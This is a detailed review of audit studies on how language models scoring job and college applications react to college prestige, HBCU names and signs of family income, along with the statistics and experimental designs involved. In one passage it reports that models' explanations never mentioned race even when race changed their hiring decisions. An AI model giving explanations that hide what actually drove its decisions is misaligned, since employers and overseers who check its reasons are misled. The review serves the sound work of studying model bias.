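flip rate = number of pairs in which the decision changes ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a model reads 100 pairs of applications and interviews only the Harvard version in six pairs and only the other version in two. The flip rate is 8%, but Harvard's net advantage is only four percentage points. A model that answered at random would have a high flip rate but favour neither college.

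Some differences in a model's decisions between applications that name different colleges are noise, because a model can score the same résumé differently each time. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave eight AI platforms the same résumés repeatedly. On one weak résumé, scores from the slower version of Gemini had a standard deviation equal to 29.5% of their average. An audit therefore needs control pairs that name the same college and differ only in a trivial detail, to measure how often the decision changes when the college doesn't.

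A test that changes only the college named needs evidence that the model can do the task. Webster found that several models that looked fairly unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A model that gives everyone 80 out of 100 will treat all colleges equally, but that is no reason to trust it. According to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint on demographic bias in résumé scoring, researchers rarely confirm that their instrument can detect bias.

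Testing a model on many pairs of applications takes little work. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of half a point, about 800 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05 points. A human recruiter would notice 800 copies of one résumé, so experiments on employers send a few varied résumés to each of many employers and assign the colleges at random. This takes far more work and gives less precise results, but it has the large advantage of recording how real employers treated applications for real vacancies.

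### How human employers respond

In *Discrimination in the credential society*, Gaddis (2015) applied for American jobs on behalf of invented Black and White graduates. Some had degrees from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, and others from less selective state universities. Employers responded to about 18% of the White applicants with elite degrees and 13% of the Black ones. Among graduates of the less selective universities, the rates were about 11% and 7%. An elite degree therefore added six or seven percentage points for both groups, but it only brought Black applicants to about the level of White applicants without one. The jobs for which Black applicants received responses also had lower pay and prestige.

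Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, studied lower-ranked colleges. In 2014 they sent more than 10,000 résumés to business and health employers in five large American cities, four for each vacancy. They took the work histories from real job seekers and assigned the colleges at random. Employers responded to 8.2% of the résumés with a callback, defined as a personal phone call or email.

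| Job | Credential | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Business, bachelor's degree required | Selective public university | 8.5% |
| | Less selective public university | 8.5% |
| | Local for-profit college | 7.8% |
| | Online for-profit college | 6.3% |
| Health, no certificate required | Public college certificate | 8.9% |
| | No certificate | 5.9% |
| | For-profit college certificate | 4.2% |
| Health, certificate required | Public college certificate | 5.8% |
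| | For-profit college certificate | 4.9% |

The clearest result is the penalty for large online for-profit colleges. Among public universities, selectivity made no difference on average. In California, for example, University of California campuses were the more selective group and California State campuses the less selective one. The selectivity estimate is not very precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 points against the selective universities to 1.9 points in their favour, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the for-profit penalty.

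The average also combines different results for higher-paid and lower-paid jobs. For jobs that paid more than $65,000, the callback rate for graduates of selective public universities was almost four percentage points higher than for graduates of less selective ones. That is a big advantage, since only 4.8% of all résumés for business jobs at that level got a callback. For lower-paid jobs, graduates of the selective universities did slightly worse, perhaps because employers expected them to turn the job down or leave soon.

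The experiment included business analyst jobs in New York. A degree from Stony Brook would probably have helped an applicant no more than one from a less selective public university if the job paid moderately, but it might have helped more if the job paid well.

For business jobs that did not require a bachelor's degree, résumés with a local community college degree got almost the same callback rate as résumés with only a high school diploma, about 10%. This compares a two-year degree with no degree, so it doesn't show how employers would treat someone who began at a community college and finished at Stony Brook.

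The health results fit Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination. Where employers had no outside check on quality, applicants with a for-profit certificate got less than half as many callbacks as those with a public one. The difference was small and not statistically significant for jobs that required a certificate, most of which also required an occupational licence. Deming and colleagues also found that callback rates rose with colleges' graduation rates and spending per student. They suggest that employers believed some colleges taught more, though they couldn't rule out that employers were guessing how able the students were before they enrolled.

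The two experiments are compatible. Employers clearly favoured applicants from Harvard, Stanford and Duke and clearly disfavoured those from online for-profit colleges, but on average they distinguished little among public universities. In the previous section's tests of models, MIT similarly stood apart while the other universities scored about the same.

### Twelve models and four groups of colleges

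The most direct test of college names on job applications comes from Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. They took ten pairs of real job descriptions and résumés from each of 40 occupations, five in which the résumé suited the job and five in which it did not. They then made 80 variants of each of the 400 pairs by changing the applicant's name and college, and had 12 models rate every variant from 1 to 10, which produced 384,000 ratings.

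The colleges came from four groups of four:

- **Ivy League:** Harvard, Yale, Princeton and Columbia.
- **HBCUs:** Howard, Spelman, Morehouse and North Carolina A&T.
- **Women's colleges:** Wellesley, Smith, Bryn Mawr and Mount Holyoke.
- **Lesser-known colleges:** Central Arkansas, Western Carolina, Eastern Michigan and Southern Illinois.

For each model and occupation, Iso and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the applicant's gender, race and college group. They used a method known as the lasso, which chooses the coefficients β to minimise

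sum of squared errors + λ × sum of |β|

The second term penalises every coefficient, so the method sets weak ones to exactly zero. The researchers counted an occupation as showing an education effect if a college coefficient remained nonzero. Their main finding is that education effects were more common than gender or race effects. Eight occupations (20%) showed an education effect with Meta's Llama 3, rising to 16 (40%) with Llama 3.1.

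This count is a poor measure of effect size, because a coefficient can be tiny and still remain nonzero under the lasso, and the number of nonzero coefficients depends on λ. Remaining nonzero is not a test of statistical significance either, although one of the paper's captions describes it that way. College also has more chances to be counted, because its four groups give three coefficients and gender gives only one.

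The effects in the paper's tables are much milder than its headline suggests. The tables report average coefficients for women's colleges and HBCUs, each compared with the Ivy League, in three groups of occupations. For some of the models, the table below gives the largest of the three coefficients, in points on the ten-point scale. A positive number means the model preferred women's colleges or HBCUs to the Ivy League.

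| Model | Women's colleges | HBCUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | +0.222 | +0.463 |
| Llama 3 | −0.017 | +0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.034 | +0.031 |
| Yi-1.5 | −0.032 | −0.029 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.018 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | +0.010 | 0 |

For GPT-4o, five of the six coefficients are zero and the sixth is a hundredth of a point. The largest for Llama 3.1 is 0.034. Since the models gave whole-number ratings, that is equivalent to about one résumé in 30 losing a single point. Llama 3.1 also rated HBCU graduates slightly *above* Ivy League graduates, so its education effect is not simply a preference for prestige. (An HBCU name can also suggest an applicant's race, which makes this comparison hard to interpret.)

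The large numbers come from models that could barely do the task. Iso and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a model rated a suitable résumé above an unsuitable one, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 1 scored only slightly higher than that, while the newer models reached about 90%. Iso and colleagues interpret Llama 1's high ratings for HBCU graduates as a way of offsetting other biases, but noise seems a more likely explanation because the model could hardly tell good matches from bad ones.

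The averages may understate the effect, because positive and negative coefficients in different occupations cancel out and the lasso shrinks even the coefficients it keeps. If only 40% of occupations had any effect, an average of 0.034 could mean about 0.085 in each of those, which is still less than a tenth of a point.

More seriously, the tables have no row for the lesser-known colleges. The women's colleges in the study are selective private institutions, and Howard, Spelman and Morehouse are among the best-known HBCUs. The comparison closest to social class is between Harvard and a university like Central Arkansas, but the paper gives no coefficient for it. That difference may explain the education effect in some of the 16 occupations, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

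The prompt also told the models to consider the applicant's educational background, so a model that gave a little credit for Harvard would have been following instructions. Many employers would write a similar prompt, so the test is realistic in this respect, but it can't show what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention education.

Iso and colleagues show that a college name can change a rating and that a newer version of a model can be more sensitive to it than the previous one, but not that the models they tested strongly preferred elite colleges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so even the most recent results are about models that are now old.

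### Elite degrees in Chinese job advertisements

Employers in China have clearer official labels for college tier than employers in the United States. Project 985, a government funding programme, covered 39 leading universities, and the broader Project 211 covered a little over 100, including those 39. The "Double First-Class" list officially replaced both in 2017, but employers still use the old labels. Below these groups are the ordinary universities, then the vocational colleges. Entry depends mainly on a national examination, so a university's name is a good indicator of how its students scored at about 18.

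*Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an audit that used 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The researchers varied each candidate's gender, grades and university prestige independently, so an elite degree was no more likely than any other to come with high grades or a man's name. Several language models then selected and ranked candidates for each advertisement.

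The abstract reports that an elite degree helped women less than men, with a coefficient of −0.066 for the difference, but it does not give the size of the benefit itself. If the coefficient is on the log-odds scale, as the abstract's mention of odds suggests, an elite degree that doubled a man's odds of selection would multiply a woman's by about 1.87. High grades also helped women less, with a coefficient of −0.113, and the abstract reports that women's odds of selection were 35% lower than those of their male counterparts. Telling the models that time was short widened the gender gap in the benefit of high grades.

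The gender gap in the value of an elite degree is small, and with so many advertisements, even very small effects are statistically significant. Howell and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction in reviews of scientific papers, where a prestigious affiliation helped women more than men. The models, languages and tasks all differ, so neither result reliably shows how prestige and gender combine elsewhere.

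The audit suggests that researchers can run this kind of test at the scale of a national job market, but it leaves out the most useful number on college tier. The abstract also doesn't say which universities counted as elite, and comparing the 39 Project 985 universities with a vocational college would mean something quite different from comparing neighbouring tiers.

### Prestige cues in newer models

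In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested more recent models. Their method, ICE-Guard, uses short invented cases from ten fields, including hiring, college admission, lending and finance. Each case has two versions that differ in one of three ways: the person's name or other demographic details, a mark of prestige, or the wording of the same facts. In February 2026, they asked 11 models for a decision on each version and counted how often the two decisions differed.

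In hiring, swapping the named college for one of different prestige changed 10.9% of decisions (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 18.1%), while swapping demographic details changed 2.7%. To estimate noise, the researchers used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The decision changed in about 5% of those pairs.

The 10.9% rate comes from only 12 flips in about 110 hiring cases with a prestige swap, ten per model. Noise alone would produce five or six flips, and if each case had an independent 5% chance of flipping, 12 or more would occur about 1% of the time. But this is one of 30 combinations of field and swap, and the result narrowly misses significance when the paper's type of correction for multiple comparisons is applied to the 30 pooled results. The cases may also not be independent, because one badly written case could produce flips in several models.

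The paper's prestige category includes journal rankings and expert qualifications as well as colleges. Its college example is a change from MIT to "State University". "State University" is not a real college, so a model can't draw on anything it has learned about a particular campus. It might even take the vague name as a sign of a careless or fake résumé. The flip rate also doesn't show which version the models preferred.

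Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models respond more to prestige than to demographic cues, with average flip rates of 5.8% and 2.2% across the ten fields. Finance accounts for much of the difference. Prestige swaps changed 22.6% of decisions there, but a typical swap replaced a JP Morgan analyst with an amateur investor's blog, and that difference is arguably relevant to the decision. Without finance, the average for prestige falls to about 3.9%, which is below the noise level. Hiring is the only other field where the flip rate for prestige clearly exceeded the noise level.

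The rate of prestige flips in college admission was 0.9% at first. The researchers then had the model extract facts from the file into fixed categories and used a simple rule to make the decision. Hiring flips fell to zero, but prestige flips in admission rose to 12.2%. One likely reason is that a category such as "program fit" leaves room for judgement, and a small change in it can push an applicant over the rule's threshold.

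Across all ten fields, prestige swaps changed 2% of decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, 6% by GPT-5.2 and 10% by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures rest on about 100 cases per model, only ten of them about hiring, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model to screen applicants. They do suggest that sensitivity to prestige varies between language models, even two from the same company.

### College names beside skills and experience

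The importance of a tenth-of-a-point effect depends on what else moves the score. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured this for freelance software developers on Malt, the large European marketplace that employs the researchers. They built 10,800 profiles from every possible combination of feature values and matched each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale. The average score was 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

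The table shows how far the score fell when one feature departed from those of a strong candidate.

| Change to the profile | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

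A simple sum of such effects explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved much like a recruiter with a fixed points system. Education had very little weight in these scores, but it had more when the model ranked three freelancers side by side.

Hoffmann and colleagues varied the level of the degree but not the college, so their study can't estimate the effect of tier, though its other penalties are useful for comparison. Llama 3.1's largest college coefficient, 0.034, is about a twentieth of the penalty for distant skills and less than a sixtieth of the penalty for too little experience. The gap between MIT and Framingham State in the earlier experiments on prestige and country is larger, at about 0.3 points, which matches the penalty for having a closely related skill instead of the required one. These comparisons are rough because the models, prompts and jobs all differ.

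The size of each penalty also depends on how big a change the researchers chose. A developer with one year of experience applying for a project that asked for five is a severe mismatch, while a bachelor's degree against a master's is a mild one. Harvard against a community college would be a larger educational contrast and might well have a larger effect.

Experience probably separates applicants less in entry-level hiring than these penalties suggest. If everyone applying for the analyst job has two summer jobs and similar software skills, the big penalties apply to all of them or to none, and a small credit for the college can decide their ranking. The same credit would rarely matter for a senior post, where applicants' records differ more. An audit that uses only strong, experienced candidates could therefore miss the cases where college names affect rankings most.

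None of these studies reports how a current model scores the same applicant from a community college, a less selective state university and Stony Brook, though these distinctions matter most to people outside elite colleges. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) has much of the material for such a test, with invented applicants for 6,007 real entry-level vacancies and schools chosen to suit each location. But it compares applicants by race and gender rather than by school.

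A fair test of how models score applicants who attended community college could use transfer students. Both versions of the résumé would list the same bachelor's degree from Stony Brook, but only one would also list two earlier years at a local community college. Any difference in score would then come from where the applicant started.

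## Historically Black and other minority-serving colleges

Replacing Stony Brook with Howard University on the analyst's résumé would change two cues at once. Howard is a historically Black university in Washington, so its name makes it much more likely that the applicant is Black. It also has its own place in the college rankings. These cues might move a model's score in opposite directions. For example, the model might add three points for an applicant who seems to be Black and subtract three for a less prestigious college. The score would then stay the same, and neither cue would appear to affect it.

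American law defines historically Black colleges and universities as those founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black Americans, and there are about 100. At Hispanic-serving institutions, at least a quarter of undergraduates must be Hispanic. Tribal colleges mainly serve Native American students, and tribes chartered most of them. The name "Howard" is strong evidence of an applicant's race. The name of a Hispanic-serving institution is weaker evidence of ethnicity, because up to three-quarters of its students may not be Hispanic, and a name like the University of California, Riverside doesn't indicate its status.

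An HBCU's name can also say something about a credential that national rank misses. In the dataset behind *Counting Who Counts* (2026), a study of Black women with American doctorates in mathematics, every college that had produced three or more of them was an HBCU. Spelman led with 27, and Howard was next with five. These are counts rather than success rates, so they partly reflect where Black women enrolled.

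### Realistic prompts and racial gaps

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) contains the most informative test of HBCU names in hiring. Karvonen and Marks first tested the effect of applicants' names, putting Black- and White-associated names for both men and women on each résumé. Seven models read up to 120 real information technology résumés and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get an interview. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

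With simple prompts, the average racial gap was two percentage points or less in every model. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, all seven models favoured Black candidates. The gap was 6.6 points for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.9 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Among the four open-weight models, the gap ranged from 2.1 points for Gemma-2 27B to nearly 12 for Mistral Small 24B. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

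The instructions against bias did not prevent these gaps. But every published result includes one of the four instructions, so the study can't show whether they reduced the gaps, had no effect or made them worse.

The gaps shrank when the prompt asked for a brief explanation before the decision, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by just under four points. When the prompt also told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps were between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted Black candidates at twice the rate of White ones (12.6% and 6.3%). The researchers found no explanation that mentioned race, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, so an employer who checked only the explanations would have missed the problem.

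### Race inferred from a college

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added a line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either an HBCU (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university in the same city (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta). They ran this test only on the four open models. The table gives average gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, with Meta's details in the prompt. Positive numbers mean higher interview rates for candidates with Black-associated names or HBCU affiliations. The last column shows the college gap after a change to the model's internals.

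| Model | Names | Colleges | Colleges, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The effect had the same direction in all 16 combinations of model and instruction. College affiliation alone therefore shifted decisions on résumés without names, which is a problem for employers who hide names to prevent racial bias.

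The size of the race effect is less certain. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges they considered broadly comparable academically, but Georgetown and Emory are more selective and usually rank higher. If the models favoured higher-ranked colleges at all, the race cue outweighed that preference, and the effect of race alone would be larger than the table suggests. Morehouse is a men's college, which may also have reduced the HBCU advantage, since these models tended to favour women.

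Membership in an alumni network is also a weaker credential than a degree. A model's judgement might depend on the rank of the college that awarded the degree but not on the rank of the network's college, so an applicant with a Morehouse degree might not get the same advantage.

### The internal edit, step by step

The edit works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while reading. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing:

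1. They ran the model on invented scenarios involving Black and White people, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction, u, along which the two groups' activations differ.
3. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
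4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average is 3 for Black people and 1 for White people, so b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 would both move to 2, and the rest of each activation would stay the same. The researchers made a similar edit for gender and applied both edits at every layer and to every piece of text.

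When names signalled race and the prompt contained Meta's details, the edit reduced the average racial gap to under one point in all four models. Its effect on the college gaps is good evidence that much of the HBCU advantage came from the models' inferences about race, because the scenarios used to find the direction did not signal race through colleges.

After the edit, two models leaned slightly towards Georgetown and Emory. This may be due to noise, overcorrection by the edit, or a remaining preference for prestige.

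The edit had side effects. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Mistral and Gemma-2 lost less than half a point. The edit also changed interview rates. In the college test, under one of the instructions, Gemma-3 12B accepted 46% of the Georgetown and Emory candidates and 52% of the HBCU candidates before the edit, and about 74% of both groups after it. Removing a preference shouldn't raise both groups far above the favoured group's earlier rate, so the edit probably removed something besides race, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model usually don't have.

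### Fourteen models and applicants' names

Racial gaps were much smaller in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the June 2026 audit of 14 models. Each model gave yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was Black- or White-coded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points the paper cites from a large experiment on human employers.

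In all 13 later models, the gap ran the other way, in favour of Black-coded names. Four of the gaps were too small to distinguish from zero, and the other nine ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of the nine are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. The paper suggests that developers' later stages of training reversed the old bias. This is plausible, but the audit included only one model from before the change and didn't test the effect of training directly.

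Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured Black-coded names by 0.4 points in the audit and by 8.4 points in the Meta prompts of Karvonen and Marks. The audit's prompts named the firm and the job but included no text about company culture or instruction against bias, and its applicants were invented and sought entry-level jobs. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A model that looks neutral with one prompt may not be neutral in an employer's own system.

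Other evidence on race is mixed. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that all 18 models tested rated applicants described as Black higher for a management job, by an average of 1.14 points out of 100. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models favoured Black candidates and women for software jobs. But *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a large audit in which Black men received lower scores, and a study of résumé search in which White-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons.

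### Why a null result for names doesn't settle the matter

The two applicants in each of the audit's pairs had attended the same school, so any effect of the school cancelled out. A model could treat Black and White names identically and still mark down every graduate of a little-known HBCU. Most of those graduates are Black, so the model would disadvantage Black applicants as a group while passing the test on names.

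A model can also have a high flip rate when its average gap is tiny. For GPT-oss-120b, the audit's gap was only 0.16 points but the flip rate was about 12%, split almost evenly between the two groups. Some of those flips may be noise or quirks of particular names. HBCUs could show a similar pattern, with an advantage for Howard and a penalty for less famous colleges cancelling out in the average.

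Developers have good reason to train models not to respond to racial names, since most audits test for that, but this training may not extend to other clues about race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and found no gap in approvals. However, the difference between the two groups inside the model grew from layer to layer. Shifting the activations for approved White-named applicants towards the average for Black-named applicants could reverse nearly all the decisions.

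This was a much stronger intervention than adding a college to a résumé, so it shows only that the suppressed information could still affect decisions. But Gemma-3 12B is one of the two models that favoured HBCUs by 7.6 points in the hiring test. A model can therefore look neutral on names in one task and respond strongly to colleges in another.

The direction of any effect may also depend on the task. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, GPT-4o gave somewhat simpler explanations to HBCU students than to Ivy League students. Tests that vary only names would not settle whether college affected outcomes in disputes such as the race-discrimination case against the software company Workday or complaints about loan prices for HBCU graduates.

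### Separating race from rank

A two-by-two design can separate the cues by including every combination of them. Chupilkin did this for race and education level, and found that having a degree was worth 2.13 points in hiring, nearly twice as much as being described as Black. That experiment varied whether applicants had a degree but not where they had earned it. A version for colleges could use four universities in or near Washington and Maryland:

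| | HBCU | Not an HBCU |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prestige | Howard University | American University |
| Lower prestige | Bowie State University | Frostburg State University |

Howard and American are both private universities in Washington, and they are much closer to each other in the usual rankings than Howard and Georgetown are. Bowie State and Frostburg State are both regional public universities in Maryland. Every version of the résumé would list the same bachelor's degree and omit the applicant's name.

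Let H, A, B and F be the interview rates for Howard, American, Bowie State and Frostburg State. Three quantities then summarise the results:

HBCU effect = ½ × [(H − A) + (B − F)]

prestige effect = ½ × [(H − B) + (A − F)]

interaction = (H − A) − (B − F)

Suppose the rates are 52% for Howard, 50% for American, 47% for Bowie State and 42% for Frostburg State. The HBCU effect is 3.5 points and the prestige effect is 6.5. The interaction is −3 points because being an HBCU adds two points at the higher prestige level and five at the lower.

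A researcher who compared only Bowie State with American would find the HBCU graduate three points behind and might report a penalty for HBCUs, even though both HBCUs did better than their counterparts. A researcher who compared only Howard with Frostburg State would find the HBCU graduate ten points ahead and might attribute the whole gap to race.

A good study would use several universities in each cell, because Howard is unusually famous. It would also avoid single-sex colleges such as Spelman and Morehouse unless it tested gender too. In this example, the prestige effect also includes the difference between private and public universities. If the four rates are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the HBCU effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many résumés.

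A further version could state the applicant's race on every résumé. If the HBCU effect disappeared, the model had probably been using the college to infer race. If the effect remained, the model was responding to something else about HBCUs, such as their reputation or the traits the model associates with people who choose them.

Existing studies fill only part of this table. Karvonen and Marks covered the top row, though the colleges they compared were not perfectly matched on prestige. Iso and colleagues also included lesser-known non-HBCUs, but their near-zero HBCU coefficients for newer models could mean either that neither race nor rank mattered or that an advantage for race offset a penalty for rank. Neither study included less prestigious HBCUs like Bowie State, so researchers can't tell whether the advantage Howard and Morehouse received extends to the many less famous HBCUs.

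### Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges

No published experiment appears to have tested how models respond to the name of a Hispanic-serving institution or a tribal college. The nearest evidence comes from *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), in which five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for six racial or ethnic groups. The Native American versions mentioned "tribal college programs or reservation community projects", and the Black versions mentioned HBCU-related programmes. The Hispanic versions listed a professional network and fluent Spanish but no college.

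The Native American and White versions tended to get the lowest salary estimates, though the order varied between models. This is weak evidence about tribal colleges, because the versions also differed in names and activities, and the Hispanic, Arab and Asian versions listed an extra language. In a separate check, models identified the Native American versions as Native American only 48% of the time.

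Many tribal colleges mainly award two-year degrees, so a researcher could compare the same associate degree from Diné College, on the Navajo Nation, and from Northland Pioneer College, a community college in the same part of Arizona. For Hispanic-serving institutions, the researcher would first need to check whether the model associates the college with Hispanic students. If it doesn't, changing the college's name would mostly test the effect of its rank.

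## College tier and signs of family income

Researchers can test for racial bias by changing the applicant's name, but family income has no equally clear marker on a résumé. If a model scores the analyst applicant lower with a degree from Stony Brook than with one from Columbia, it may be treating the degree as a sign of lower family income or of lower ability, or it may simply favour a famous name. The difference in scores is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

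### Three tests for an income proxy

Three questions help to separate these explanations:

1. Does the model infer income from the college name? For this inference test, a researcher gives the model only the name and asks how likely a graduate is to come from each fifth of the income distribution. Tax data supply the right answers for American colleges.
2. Does the effect of tier shrink once the application states the family's income? This is the stated-income test.
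3. Does the model treat stated hardship as it treats a low-tier name? This is the hardship test.

The stated-income test gives a simple measure:

share of the tier effect that runs through income = (gap with income unstated − gap with income stated) ÷ gap with income unstated

If Columbia leads by 0.30 points when neither résumé mentions money, and by 0.10 when both say the parents earned $40,000 a year, stating the income removes two-thirds of the lead. Any extra information might make a model rely less on the college, so the researcher also needs a control line of similar length about an unrelated subject.

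The hardship test checks whether stating poverty raises or lowers an applicant's score. If a low-tier college name lowers the score because it suggests poverty, stated poverty should lower it too. If stated poverty raises the score instead, the tier penalty probably has another cause. The exception is a model that treats poverty applicants disclose differently from poverty it infers, which is plausible if its developers trained it to be considerate about hardship.

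### Stated hardship in college admissions

In the largest experiment on income cues, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) invented 30,000 applicants to American colleges. Each profile listed grades, an SAT score, and the number of activities, leadership roles and awards. It also gave the applicant's ZIP code, whether their high school was public or private, whether they qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they would be the first in their family to attend college. The researchers used published admissions statistics to link these features, so richer applicants tended to have higher SAT scores and more activities.

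Four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) then acted as admissions officers at 60 colleges, which were sorted into three groups by selectivity. Stony Brook was in the least selective group. Applicants were seeking entry to these colleges, so the study does not test how a model treats a college already on someone's record. Each model judged 10,000 applicants per college twice, once with the college's exact acceptance rate in the prompt and once with only a range. That made 4.8 million one-word decisions, and the researchers collected about 240,000 more with short explanations.

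The table gives odds ratios for the one-word decisions. An odds ratio is the odds of admission with a feature divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The first figure in each cell comes from prompts that gave only a range for the acceptance rate, and the second from prompts that gave the exact rate. Llama is missing because it rejected almost everyone.

| Feature | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
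|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a fee waiver | 2.25 / 4.15 | 2.04 / 2.42 | 1.86 / 1.59 |
| First in family to attend college | 1.89 / 3.12 | 5.75 / 5.97 | 10.30 / 6.96 |
| ZIP code one income fifth richer | 1.06 / 1.08 | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Public rather than private high school | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Performance one fifth higher | 2.73 / 2.79 | 2.94 / 2.72 | 2.45 / 2.85 |

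(The paper's text gives the range for fee waivers as 1.86 to 5.87, but no estimate in its results table is above 4.15.)

These effects differ greatly in size. For an applicant with a 20% chance of admission, Gemma's odds ratio of 2.25 for a fee waiver would raise that chance to 36%, and Qwen's 10.30 for a first-generation student would raise it to 72%. Moving the applicant from the poorest fifth of ZIP codes to the richest, at 1.06 per step, would raise it only to 24%. For Qwen, being a first-generation student raised the odds of admission as much as moving up 2.6 fifths on a performance measure based mostly on grades and test scores.

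Stated hardship therefore helped applicants a great deal, while indirect signs of affluence helped slightly. Applicants from poorer ZIP codes did not gain, so the models were not treating a poor ZIP code as a weaker version of a fee waiver.

The slight advantage for affluence is weak evidence that the models favored applicants for being wealthy. The regression controlled for performance only in fifths, and within each fifth the richer applicants probably still had somewhat better SAT scores. The prompts also included instructions to use only stated information and not to infer anything missing. A small model may be unable to identify rich ZIP codes anyway. Every profile also stated whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver, so the ZIP code added little information about family income.

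A college name, like a ZIP code, only suggests family income, while a fee waiver is direct evidence of it. The large preference for applicants with stated hardship is therefore a poor guide to how these models would treat someone whose only sign of a modest background was a degree from a regional public university.

### Written explanations and the preference for poorer applicants

In the regressions, asking for an explanation mostly appeared to weaken the preference for poorer applicants, although according to the paper's abstract it amplifies that preference. With explanations, the odds ratio for first-generation students fell from 1.89 to 1.38 in Gemma, from 5.75 to 3.54 in Mistral and from 10.30 to 7.22 in Qwen. The odds ratio for fee waivers fell from 2.04 to 1.70 in Mistral, but rose from 2.25 to 3.67 in Gemma and from 1.86 to 2.10 in Qwen.

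The abstract's claim rests on other evidence. When the models had to explain their decisions, they reversed rejections more often for poorer applicants. Nghiem and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 of the explanations. It labelled 67% as discussing first-generation status, 44% fee waivers, 11% the type of high school and 5% the ZIP code. It also labelled 34% as using hardship to make up for a weaker record.

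Both findings can be true. Suppose a model admits 30% of poorer applicants and 10% of richer ones, and explanations raise these rates to 40% and 18%. A larger share of the poorer group moves from rejection to admission, and the gap widens from 20 points to 22, but the odds ratio falls from 3.9 to 3.0.

Explanations also weakened the effect of academic performance in two of the models. In Mistral, the odds ratio for performance fell from 2.94 to 1.58. Being a first-generation student had the same effect on Mistral's decisions as a rise of 1.6 quintiles in performance without an explanation, and 2.8 quintiles with one. This figure barely changed in Qwen and halved in Gemma. "Amplifies" fairly describes how openly the models cited hardship, and perhaps how Mistral weighed hardship against grades, but not the preference in general.

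Llama started admitting applicants once it had to give reasons, and in that condition it was the only model that favoured those from public high schools (odds ratio 1.12). It rejected one applicant to Amherst College partly because two indirect signs of affluence, a private school and college-educated parents, might indicate "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values".

### Advice about where to study

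In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied the link in reverse by telling models a student's class and asking which universities to apply to. Their 360 invented students covered every combination of three genders, 40 nationalities and a "high-class", "moderate-class" or "low-class" financial background. Each student asked for three master's programmes with "a good chance of acceptance". Three small open models answered every request ten times.

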